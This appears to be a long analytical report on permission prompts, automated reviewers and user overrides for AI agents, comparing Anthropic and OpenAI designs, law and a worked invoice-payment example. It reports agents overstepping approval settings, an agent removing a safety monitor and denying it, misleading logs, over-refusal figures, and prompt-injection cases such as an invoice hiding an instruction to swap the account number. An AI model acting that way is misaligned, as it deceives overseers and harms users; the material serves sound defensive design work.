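A user who must change modes to make a single exception also switches off the reviewer for everything that follows. Nurses do something similar when they run an infusion pump without its drug library to get past one hard limit. Leaving auto mode also restores the broad allow rules that Claude Code had suspended. A user with a rule allowing all Python commands who switches to Manual mode to upload one file will have neither a reviewer nor a prompt for Python programs until they switch back.

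### How OpenAI's Codex differs

Codex relies more on the sandbox. By default, it can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands without asking, and needs approval only to go beyond those limits. With Auto-review turned on, a second AI agent decides on most requests for approval.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven, which is about 1% of the requests it received and 0.07% of all actions. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

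In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 83% implied by Anthropic's test, because Anthropic used real ones.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex ends the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, while Claude Code responds to repeated blocks by returning to approval prompts. The Codex user can then pick one denied action from a list and approve it for a single retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account when it checks the retry, but can still refuse.

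This retry is closer to a true override than Anthropic's change of mode, because the reviewer stays on for all other actions. It also takes more effort than clicking "allow" in a prompt, since the user has to open the list and find the action. Neither company has reported whether people use these options carefully.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, to compare how well the two products resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. The firm made 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

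Part of the difference comes from the models themselves. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against OpenAI's model, while Claude's reviewer had almost none left to stop. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, which could change its result.

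### Agents that browse, send and buy

Outside coding, approval designs vary even within one company. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and offered no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without approval, although the chat mode needed permission to do the same.

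The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting didn't always trigger a prompt. In one test, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and when Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Writing a draft is fairly harmless, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked, and may watch the agent less closely if they believe every action needs approval.

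People without a software background may respond to prompts differently from programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without this background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

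One group of participants approved or refused each action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules before the day began. They chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

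| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that set their own rules blocked the least. They mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. People who were asked about every action approved unrequested ones only 40% of the time.

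Part of that gap arises because participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But across all unrequested actions, however the group's rules handled them, 60% still went ahead. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already taken care of the risk. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

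The automated-review group offers a small test of whether fewer, more relevant prompts make people more careful. Seven of its ten prompts concerned actions that went beyond the task, compared with seven of 18 in the group asked to approve every action. Yet the automated-review group approved slightly more of those seven, 46% compared with 40%. A session of about eleven minutes may be too short for that group to learn that most of its prompts matter, or for the other group to tire of theirs.

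Some participants may have wanted the agent to do more than the task required. More than 80% of those asked in each group let it phone the airport to confirm the flight, which was unlikely to harm anyone. They were much warier of a public post saying that the user was travelling, which only 21% of the people asked to approve every action allowed.

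## Which of an AI agent's safeguards may its user switch off?

A user can override an AI agent by stopping it, for example by pressing "stop" while it deletes files. A user can also override a safeguard to let the agent continue, as when they approve a deletion that the agent's automated reviewer has blocked.

A mistaken stop usually wastes some time, whereas approving the wrong action can cause the damage the safeguard was meant to prevent. But stopping can also do harm, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, says a model should take precautions such as making a backup before a step that can't be undone, in case someone shuts it down partway (OpenAI, 2025).

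### What European law requires

Most law on human oversight is about stopping or correcting an AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) and those built into regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

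Article 14 does not give anyone the right to remove a limit on what the system does. A recruiter must be able to reject an agent's shortlist, but can't use Article 14 to demand that the agent search applicants' private social media accounts. The rules on speed assistance, by contrast, guarantee that drivers can override the safeguard.

These duties don't apply yet. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys' account of the Commission's proposal to amend the Act, lists human oversight among the requirements to be postponed. The amendments are now in force. The obligations for Annex III systems take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and those for Annex I follow in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

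A general coding agent belongs to neither group unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes. So for most of today's agents, their makers decide which safeguards a user can switch off.

### Four layers of authority

The law sets the outer limits on what an agent may do. Within those limits, the company that trains the model fixes some rules and sets defaults for the rest. A business that builds a product on the model can change some of those defaults, and the user can change whatever the business has left open. Suppose a bank offers its customers an agent. Data protection law limits what the agent may do with their records, the model's maker has trained it to refuse help with weapons, the bank confines it to banking, and the customer tells it to leave out pleasantries.

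Anthropic calls the business that deploys its model to users the "operator", while OpenAI calls it the "developer". "Deploying business" is a clearer term, because "developer" could also mean OpenAI, which develops the model.

OpenAI notes in its 2025 text that some customers who build on its models are also the end users. A pupil whose school's tutoring app won't give full solutions could pay for direct access to the same model and write different instructions. The rules a business sets for its product therefore protect that product's purpose but can't reliably protect the public, so rules that protect other people have to come from the model's maker or the law.

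These documents cover how a model should behave, but the software around the model also restrains an agent, for example through approval prompts. A user who tells the agent to stop worrying about deletions may still get a prompt before each one. Turning off the prompts also doesn't tell the agent to be less careful.

### What OpenAI lets each layer change

OpenAI gives every rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. In the 2025 version, "root" rules were fixed for everyone, and only OpenAI could vary "system" rules, for example according to a user's age. Businesses deploying the model could change developer-level defaults, and either they or users could change user-level ones. Even an implicit request could override "guidelines", the lowest level. For example, a user who asked the model to talk like a realistic pirate had also allowed it to swear.

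OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The main change for agents is that a user can now explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects, such as spending money, sending emails or deleting files. That principle has moved from the root level to the user level.

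In an example from the 2025 text, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wanted the agent to show the user the list first, and to suggest archiving the emails because that is easier to undo. Under the new version, the user can presumably tell the agent to skip both precautions. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That seems plausible, because under the older text a user and an agent could already agree on which side effects were acceptable.

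OpenAI keeps most rules adjustable because it doesn't want to be paternalistic. It said in 2025 that it imposed root rules only where it believed the whole range of businesses and users needed them. It gave deploying businesses wide freedom partly because it expected those that restrict their users too much to lose customers. That argument works for a recipe app with ten competitors but is weaker for an agent chosen by an employer or a school, because its users can't easily leave.

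The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers how long a permission lasts. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that a model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. A preference the model has inferred from past conversations also may not override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority. Both rules help prevent a single override from becoming an allow rule that nobody chose.

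Even a real allow rule has limits. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the supplier's bank details have changed. Such a change is a common sign of fraud, so the agent interrupts in the few cases where the user is most likely to say no.

When a user seems about to make a mistake, OpenAI wants the model to act as a soft stop, naming the specific risk and leaving the decision to the user. The Spec's example is an angry email that the user may later regret. The model can help the user think it over, but should not treat its prediction that the user will change their mind as a decision the user has already made.

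Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because several considerations favour the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An agent asking about changed bank details is an easy case. It is harder to decide what an agent should do when its user has switched off confirmations for a night's work and it then reaches a payment ten times larger than usual.

OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had said a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The new Spec prohibits models from circumventing monitoring, correction or shutdown. But rules about which people may switch off a safeguard achieve little if the agent can switch it off on its own, so the most important limits also need enforcement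 outside the model.

### How Anthropic's constitution compares

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sorts rules in a broadly similar way. A few are fixed, and deploying businesses or users can adjust many others.

| Who can lift the rule | OpenAI's models | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Not insulting the user, who may ask to be "roasted" | Suggesting professional help in a conversation about personal struggles, if there is no sign of danger |
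| Only the deploying business | A maths tutor's rule against giving the full solution | A restriction to one subject, such as coding |
| Nobody | Refusing to help make a bomb | Refusing serious help with a bioweapons attack |

In OpenAI's tutoring example, a pupil tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the pupil has less authority than the business that set the rule.

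The companies differ more in how they decide cases that no rule settles. OpenAI relies mostly on ranked rules, while Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and expects Claude to apply them with judgement. Anthropic accepts that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps some "hard constraints" for especially dangerous behaviour. But it argues that a model can apply such rules badly in situations their writers didn't foresee, or follow them too rigidly. Clinicians have the same complaint about hard stops in prescribing software.

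OpenAI's approach makes it easier for users to find out in advance what they may change, since they can look up a rule's level. With Claude, they may have to make a request to find out, and a slightly different request may get a different answer. But a model that understands why a rule exists may be better at recognising a case where the rule does no good.

Claude's constitution, as quoted in van Riel's *Claude's New Constitution*, compares a deploying business's instructions to those of a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted employer". It also gives users some protections that the business can't remove. If someone's life is at risk, for example, Claude should point them to emergency services, even in an app meant only for discussing cookery.

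The companies' own interests also affect the rules. Yuval Shany praises the openness of Claude's constitution but reads it as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and deploying businesses (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). OpenAI's 2025 text listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A user who is refused can't always tell whether the refusal protects a stranger or the company. The case for a rule that users can't override is much stronger when the rule protects a stranger.

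### Switching safeguards off for approved users

A model can't verify who is typing. If claiming to be a hospital pharmacist or a security tester were enough to lift a safeguard, an attacker would make that claim. OpenAI's 2025 text similarly notes that if the model tailored political persuasion to anyone who described themselves and asked for it, people could get around the ban by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

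Companies can instead check users before they start and give approved ones different safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic announced two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The safeguards depend on the version a customer has access to, so a Fable user can't remove them by asking.

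OpenAI has a comparable scheme for cybersecurity, Trusted Access for Cyber. When it began in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. Approved users still had to obey rules against stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. An identity check suits independent researchers who have no organisation to apply through, but it mainly makes misuse easier to trace and doesn't establish what someone intends to do.

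The same safeguard may be worthwhile for the public but not for professionals, because a smaller share of professionals' requests is malicious. As an invented example, suppose the public and approved security staff each make 100,000 requests about hacking, and a filter refuses 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. One in 100 of the public's requests is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 of the staff's.

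| | General public | Approved security staff |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 1,000 | 10 |
| Malicious requests refused | 900 | 9 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 4,950 | About 5,000 |
| Wrongful refusals for each correct one | 5.5 | About 556 |

Lifting the filter would prevent about 5,000 wrongful refusals whether it was done for security staff or for the public, but it would let through nine malicious requests if lifted for security staff and 900 if lifted for the public. Those nine requests could be unusually harmful, though, because someone who has faked or stolen an approved identity is likely to be more determined than the average member of the public.

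Published figures on wrongful refusals would help outsiders judge whether these schemes set the right limits, but they are hard to find. The most useful figures would compare how often the public and restricted versions refuse the same set of legitimate tasks. A company would also need to count the applicants it wrongly rejects, because a small hospital's only security engineer may have as good a reason for access as a bank's whole team but much less paperwork to prove it.

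Verification establishes that a trustworthy person holds the account, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the agent also reads web pages and files that strangers wrote. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, such material has no authority by default, so an instruction hidden in a web page shouldn't count as the user's. If an injection succeeds anyway, the attacker can use an agent with weaker safeguards.

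### Should the user have the last word?

The case for user control starts from the view that adults may decide how to use their own tools. In a 2025 text, OpenAI calls its assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users", and it argued earlier that year that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. A company that refuses a legal request overrides the judgement of someone who usually knows more about the situation. Doctors and drivers make the same argument, and they are often right.

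Supporters also argue that refusals push people towards less guarded tools. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and retrain it to refuse less. No company can then monitor its use or withdraw access. Similarly, some nurses avoided the dose checks on infusion pumps by running the pumps without the drug library.

When people can switch to another model, how much harm a safeguard prevents depends on how many of them switch and how good the alternative is. Suppose a safeguard stops 100 people who would have done harm. If 40 of them turn to another model and succeed half as often with it, the safeguard still prevents 80% of the harm. If 95 turn to a model that works 90% as well, it prevents only about 15%. The effect differs between safeguards and changes as open-weight models improve.

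Harmless users switching to other agents is a separate problem. Someone who moves to an unguarded agent after being refused help with a crime novel also loses whatever protection the first agent gave against deleted files or hidden instructions. Companies that count only their refusals will not see this loss.

The opposing argument is that a user can accept a risk to themselves but not on behalf of other people. A diabetic who silences a glucose alarm mostly endangers themselves, but a driver who switches off emergency braking also endangers pedestrians who haven't agreed to the risk. By the same reasoning, a user might be free to let an agent delete their own photographs, but not to let it publish a customer's medical records or attack a hospital's network.

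This distinction is hard to apply to agents because a computer that belongs to one person often holds other people's data. A freelancer who allows every shell command may be thinking only of their own files, although the laptop also holds clients' passwords. The agent can't always tell whose data it is handling, and the user may have forgotten whose data is on the computer.

Supporters of user control can accept the principle and still object to how companies apply it. Almost any information could help someone hurt somebody else, so a company that treated every remote risk as a risk to others would leave users with very little to decide. OpenAI tried to avoid this in its 2025 text. It wanted the model to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, although a thief could use the same answer. OpenAI called this "not ideal" but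 thought it impractical to withhold all knowledge that someone might misuse, and it left such misuse to its usage policies.

The two sides disagree most about dangerous requests that are nearly always legitimate, such as testing a program for security flaws. Verification is a workable compromise for professionals who can prove what they do, but it offers little to a curious teenager or a hobbyist, who has to accept the public safeguards or use an open-weight model.

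## Which lessons carry over to AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

Researchers have studied overrides in cars, hospitals and browsers for decades, while most studies of AI agents' permissions are less than two years old. Agent designers have good reason to borrow from the older work, but some of its lessons depend on conditions that don't hold for agents.

### How an agent differs from a car

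An emergency braking system only has to detect whether the car is about to hit something, while an agent's safeguards have to assess emails, payments, deletions and programs the agent has just written. The agent can also do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods (units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. An automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

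Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, so they can mistake an attacker's text for the user's permission. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework, gives the example of an invoice with a hidden instruction that makes an assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. A damaged road sign can also mislead a speed limiter, but that error is accidental, while prompt injection is a deliberate attack.

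An agent can also argue for approval, and it can be persuasive without intending to deceive anyone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In one session, the agent added two items to a shopping cart but its log listed three, and the participant believed the log.

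Some agents can operate the override themselves. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines agents that use a phone's screen and answer its permission pop-ups, sometimes granting access the task doesn't need. Telling the agents to check whether the task required the permission greatly reduced unnecessary grants by the more permissive models, but it also made two models refuse permissions they needed.

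Irreversible loss is the one difficulty that cars share with AI agents, since no driver can undo a crash. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible action is only notifying the user. But software designers can often make an agent's action reversible, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends doing so with drafts, trial runs and recycle bins.

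### Nine rules from older safeguards

Each rule in the table is based on at least one finding from earlier in this report. The third column rates the evidence for the rule in general, and the last gives a judgment on whether it carries over to AI agents.

| Rule | A finding behind it | Support | For agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a one-time override apart from a standing exception | Lai and colleagues: drivers overrode speed control for about 9% of the distance, yet top speeds fell | Moderate; no trial compared the two | Survives |
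| Let exceptions expire | Weinberger and Felt: 26% changed their minds when a browser warning returned after a month | Good, but only from browsers | Needs changing |
| Cut needless prompts before adding friction | Felt and colleagues: 2% turned back at a second click | Good on clicks; weak on whether fewer prompts make people careful | Survives |
| Measure accuracy at the moments of decision | Park and colleagues: doctors overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that deserved attention | Strong, because it follows from arithmetic | Survives |
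| Ask about a plan more than about each step | Anthropic: users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of prompts | Weak; the two questions differ | Needs changing |
| Let no broad permission remove a narrow safeguard unnoticed | UN Regulation 152: switching off stability control can also switch off emergency braking | Clear cases, but no rates | Survives |
| Treat a high override rate as a possible design fault | Bonafide and colleagues: 13% of alarms about intensive care patients needed action | Strong as a warning sign, not as proof | Needs changing |
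| Give the override to a second person where others bear the harm | Penn Medicine: 57.2% of alerts succeeded when doctors had to call the pharmacy, against 13.5% | Mixed; four patients waited too long | Fails for a user acting alone |
| Keep hard stops few | Westefeld and Phillips: one in three 1974 seat-belt interlocks no longer worked as intended | Good | Needs changing |

Direct evidence on agents is limited, despite the number of papers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) analysed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the products asked for approval while the agent worked. None used either of the two approaches academics studied most, which try to tie the agent to the user's original intent and to label text by how much the agent should trust it.

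### Permissions that stay narrow and end

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who clicks "Always allow" when an agent asks to email a brochure, which lets the agent email any file to anyone. Their system, ConLeash, offers narrower permissions, such as searching one folder, and asks the user again when the agent goes beyond them. In 50 recorded sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 times agents crossed such a boundary.

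In a study of 16 people, participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in an ordinary design. People may therefore choose broad permissions partly because they aren't offered narrow ones, although the study was small and tested the researchers' own system. Yan similarly suggests that when a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system should propose a rule for that recipient, which the user then confirms.

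An agent's permission to override a safeguard should expire when its task ends. Chrome's compromise of one week suits a person who visits a website now and then, but an agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 60,000 actions in that time. Permission to delete files, for example, should end when the clean-up ends, with a fixed expiry date in case the task never formally finishes.

Many designs give users no way to withdraw a permission. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke one. They also found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder, and old sessions kept that access when the user reopened them. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which two permissions can cover the same data, so deleting one may leave the agent's access unchanged. A "revoke" button should therefore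 show what the agent can still access.

Researchers disagree about whether a system should learn permissions from past choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user would share data. Its high-confidence predictions were correct 94.4% of the time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. If people approve most prompts by reflex, a model that predicts their choices accurately will reproduce those reflexive approvals. Prediction looks more useful for suggesting a rule than for applying one, especially because the 2025 study also found that users grant less access after an agent makes mistakes.

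Claude Code has a sound way to stop one permission from cancelling a safeguard. According to Anthropic's documentation, if one rule is set to "ask" and a more specific rule is set to "allow", the program still asks for approval. The program enforces this itself, so the model's reasoning can't override it.

Such rules also work only if the system recognises the actions they cover. Yan built a prototype in which an AI model sorted an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. A user who has forbidden deletion would have no reason to watch for it. Withholding the password or access key that a tool needs is safer than relying on the category the model assigned it.

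### Fewer prompts that tell the user more

Specific information about the risk, one of the five kinds of friction, had mixed results in browsers, but an experiment with agents was more encouraging. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested prompts that explain what an action would lead to. Participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with an explanatory one. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

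Most of the improvement came from the facts, not how the prompt arranged them. When participants saw the same facts as a chronological log, they approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal use. If one prompt in 1,000 were for a dangerous action and people responded the same way, the better prompt would cause about 190 extra refusals of harmless actions for each dangerous one it stopped. If one in ten were, it would cause about two. Designers should therefore remove the routine prompts first, or the better prompt will mostly be a hindrance.

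*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) partly conflicts with this order. It proposes adding "strategic friction" to keep people engaged, rotating them between tasks, and flagging low-quality approvals. Friction on every prompt would repeat the mistake of Chrome's second click, but flagging careless approvals could work because it responds to how someone is deciding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's opposing view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. That view fits the base-rate arithmetic better, although Yan's participants were no more careful when most of their prompts mattered.

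More information can also mislead. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes that trusted software, not the agent, should display the exact effect of an action. One of its simulated approvers believed whatever the agent wrote. The trusted display protected this approver only after the researchers removed the agent's explanation. An approval screen should therefore leave out the agent's case for approval, even though the user loses some context.

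Accuracy is easier to measure for agents than for cars, because nobody can stage a false emergency on a motorway. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing approvers with proposals that contain a material error and blocking those proposals before they take effect. Anthropic's tester study, in which people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, used a similar method. A company could run such tests on its staff every few months and use the results to decide which approvals to keep.

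An override rate counted by prompts can understate how often an agent ends up doing what the user refused. If a user refuses five versions of an upload and approves the sixth, the user has approved only 17% of the prompts. Counting by goal would show that the upload went ahead. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer whose agent stopped asking after several refusals but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new route respected those refusals. They recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

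### Plans, second reviewers and hard stops

Research on agents gives some support for asking about the plan. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants. Plan-based supervision was associated with fewer problematic actions, but it did less to improve people's ability to step in once a problem was visible.

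Settling the plan early also helps security. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a design in which a trusted planner writes the whole plan, with branches for what the agent might find, before untrusted content can influence it. Planted instructions then can't add a step, but they could still change a detail. If an attacker has changed the account number on an invoice, an agent that follows the step "pay the account on the invoice" will pay the attacker. Someone who approved the plan could not have caught the change, because the plan didn't include the account number.

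Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, found that tasks took 13.54% less time when users checked the work at intermediate points instead of only at the end, and 39 of 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment didn't test approving a plan first, so its results don't conflict with that practice. Its method places checks where they save the most time and assumes that users can correct an error and redo the work. That assumption can fail for a payment or a public post, so the check has to come just before the action, however long the check takes.

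A second reviewer helps only if they are still paying attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Over time, they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. The study attributes this mainly to reduced effort, although it can't rule out that some of the extra trust was justified. A company can limit the problem by sending a second reviewer only the few actions that could seriously harm others, and by giving that person information that didn't come through the agent. The rule doesn't work for the many users who have no second reviewer, such as a freelancer working at night.

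Hard stops suit agents best when they govern who can give permission. An agent must never treat text in a document as the user's consent, and it must never answer its own approval prompt. Both stops can be absolute because people seldom have a legitimate need for an exception and can still approve the action themselves. Software outside the model has to enforce both stops.

Limits on amounts are harder to enforce. *Janus* (2026) tested a fixed check on loans approved by an AI model. A reviewer programmed to approve everything let through 41 loans declared above the limit, and the check refused all of them. But it allowed payment of seven others because the declared amount was lower than the real request. A hard stop that relies on the agent's description of an action can fail when that description is wrong.

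### Paying an invoice to a new payee

Suppose a shop owner has given an agent access to her email and business bank account. She asks it to pay a £1,840 invoice from a printing firm she has never paid before. The following design applies the rules above. Its time limits are judgements, since no study has tested them.

| Stage | What the design does |
|---|---|
| The agent does this freely | Finds the invoice, reads that email thread, compares the amount with the order and prepares a payment without sending it |
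| The owner confirms | The payee's name, full account number and amount; that this is a first payment to the account; where the number came from; and whether the bank can recall the money |
| The permission expires | After one payment, after 30 minutes, or as soon as any detail changes |
| The system records | Her request, the invoice, the source of the account number, the screen she saw, her decision and the bank's reply |
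| The system refuses | Changes of payee that come from an email or invoice, payments above her limit, and any attempt by the agent to confirm a payment, add a trusted payee or raise the limit |

The agent can read the thread freely because reading doesn't move money, but the thread may contain planted text, so the agent shouldn't be able to send payments or emails at this stage. It also doesn't need to look through her past transactions. Only 35% of the people who approved every action individually let Yan's simulated agent read recent bank transactions for a trip budget.

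The confirmation screen is the last safeguard before a payment is sent. *GreyZone* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, describes a run in which a banking assistant chose a payee other than the supplier registered on the invoice, then asked the user to confirm the payment, as its instructions required. A screen that said only "Pay this invoice?" would not have shown the user that the payee was different. The bank's software should fill in the screen from the payment order itself, so that the user sees where the money will go.

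Even a good screen works only if she notices a wrong number, and she has never seen the right one. The design therefore has her phone the printer, using a number from its website or the original order, and type in the last four digits of the account number that the printer reads out. This step rules out the wrong answer, as typing five letters of a drug's name does at a hospital cabinet. Copying the digits from the invoice would prove nothing, because an attacker would have changed them there.

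The call might take five minutes, or about 100 minutes a year if she pays 20 new suppliers. For suppliers she pays regularly, she can create an allow rule limited to one account and a monthly amount. The rule lapses after a year or when the account details change. *A2AS* also recommends having a person confirm bank details, but warns that employees can't be relied on to check invoices at scale, so it makes sense to focus on first payments.

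Payment technology already has expiring permissions. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes the Agent Payments Protocol, in which an agent carries digitally signed permissions with a narrow scope and an expiry time. In the shop owner's case, the permission should also name the account, so that a swapped account number makes it invalid.

Her limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. With a cap of £2,000 per payment and no other limit, an agent that made 20 wrong payments could lose £40,000. *ActWithin* (2026) proposes a way to bound the total an agent can wrongly pay across a batch. The bound holds only if the software enforces it and has the right information, which it would not have in a case like the misdeclared loans.

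The system writes its record before the payment goes out, as *Janus* proposes, and keeps it where the agent can't edit it. The record would show whether the wrong number came from the invoice, the agent or the owner, but it won't bring the money back.

She could still defeat the design by skipping the call and copying the last four digits from the invoice. Every check would then pass, and the attacker would get £1,840. Holding first payments for a day would give her time to cancel if the real printer asked why it hadn't been paid, or if she changed her mind. Yan suggests a short countdown for actions that users can reverse, and a payment on hold is reversible until the hold ends. If the printer needs the money today, she can make the payment herself in the bank's app.
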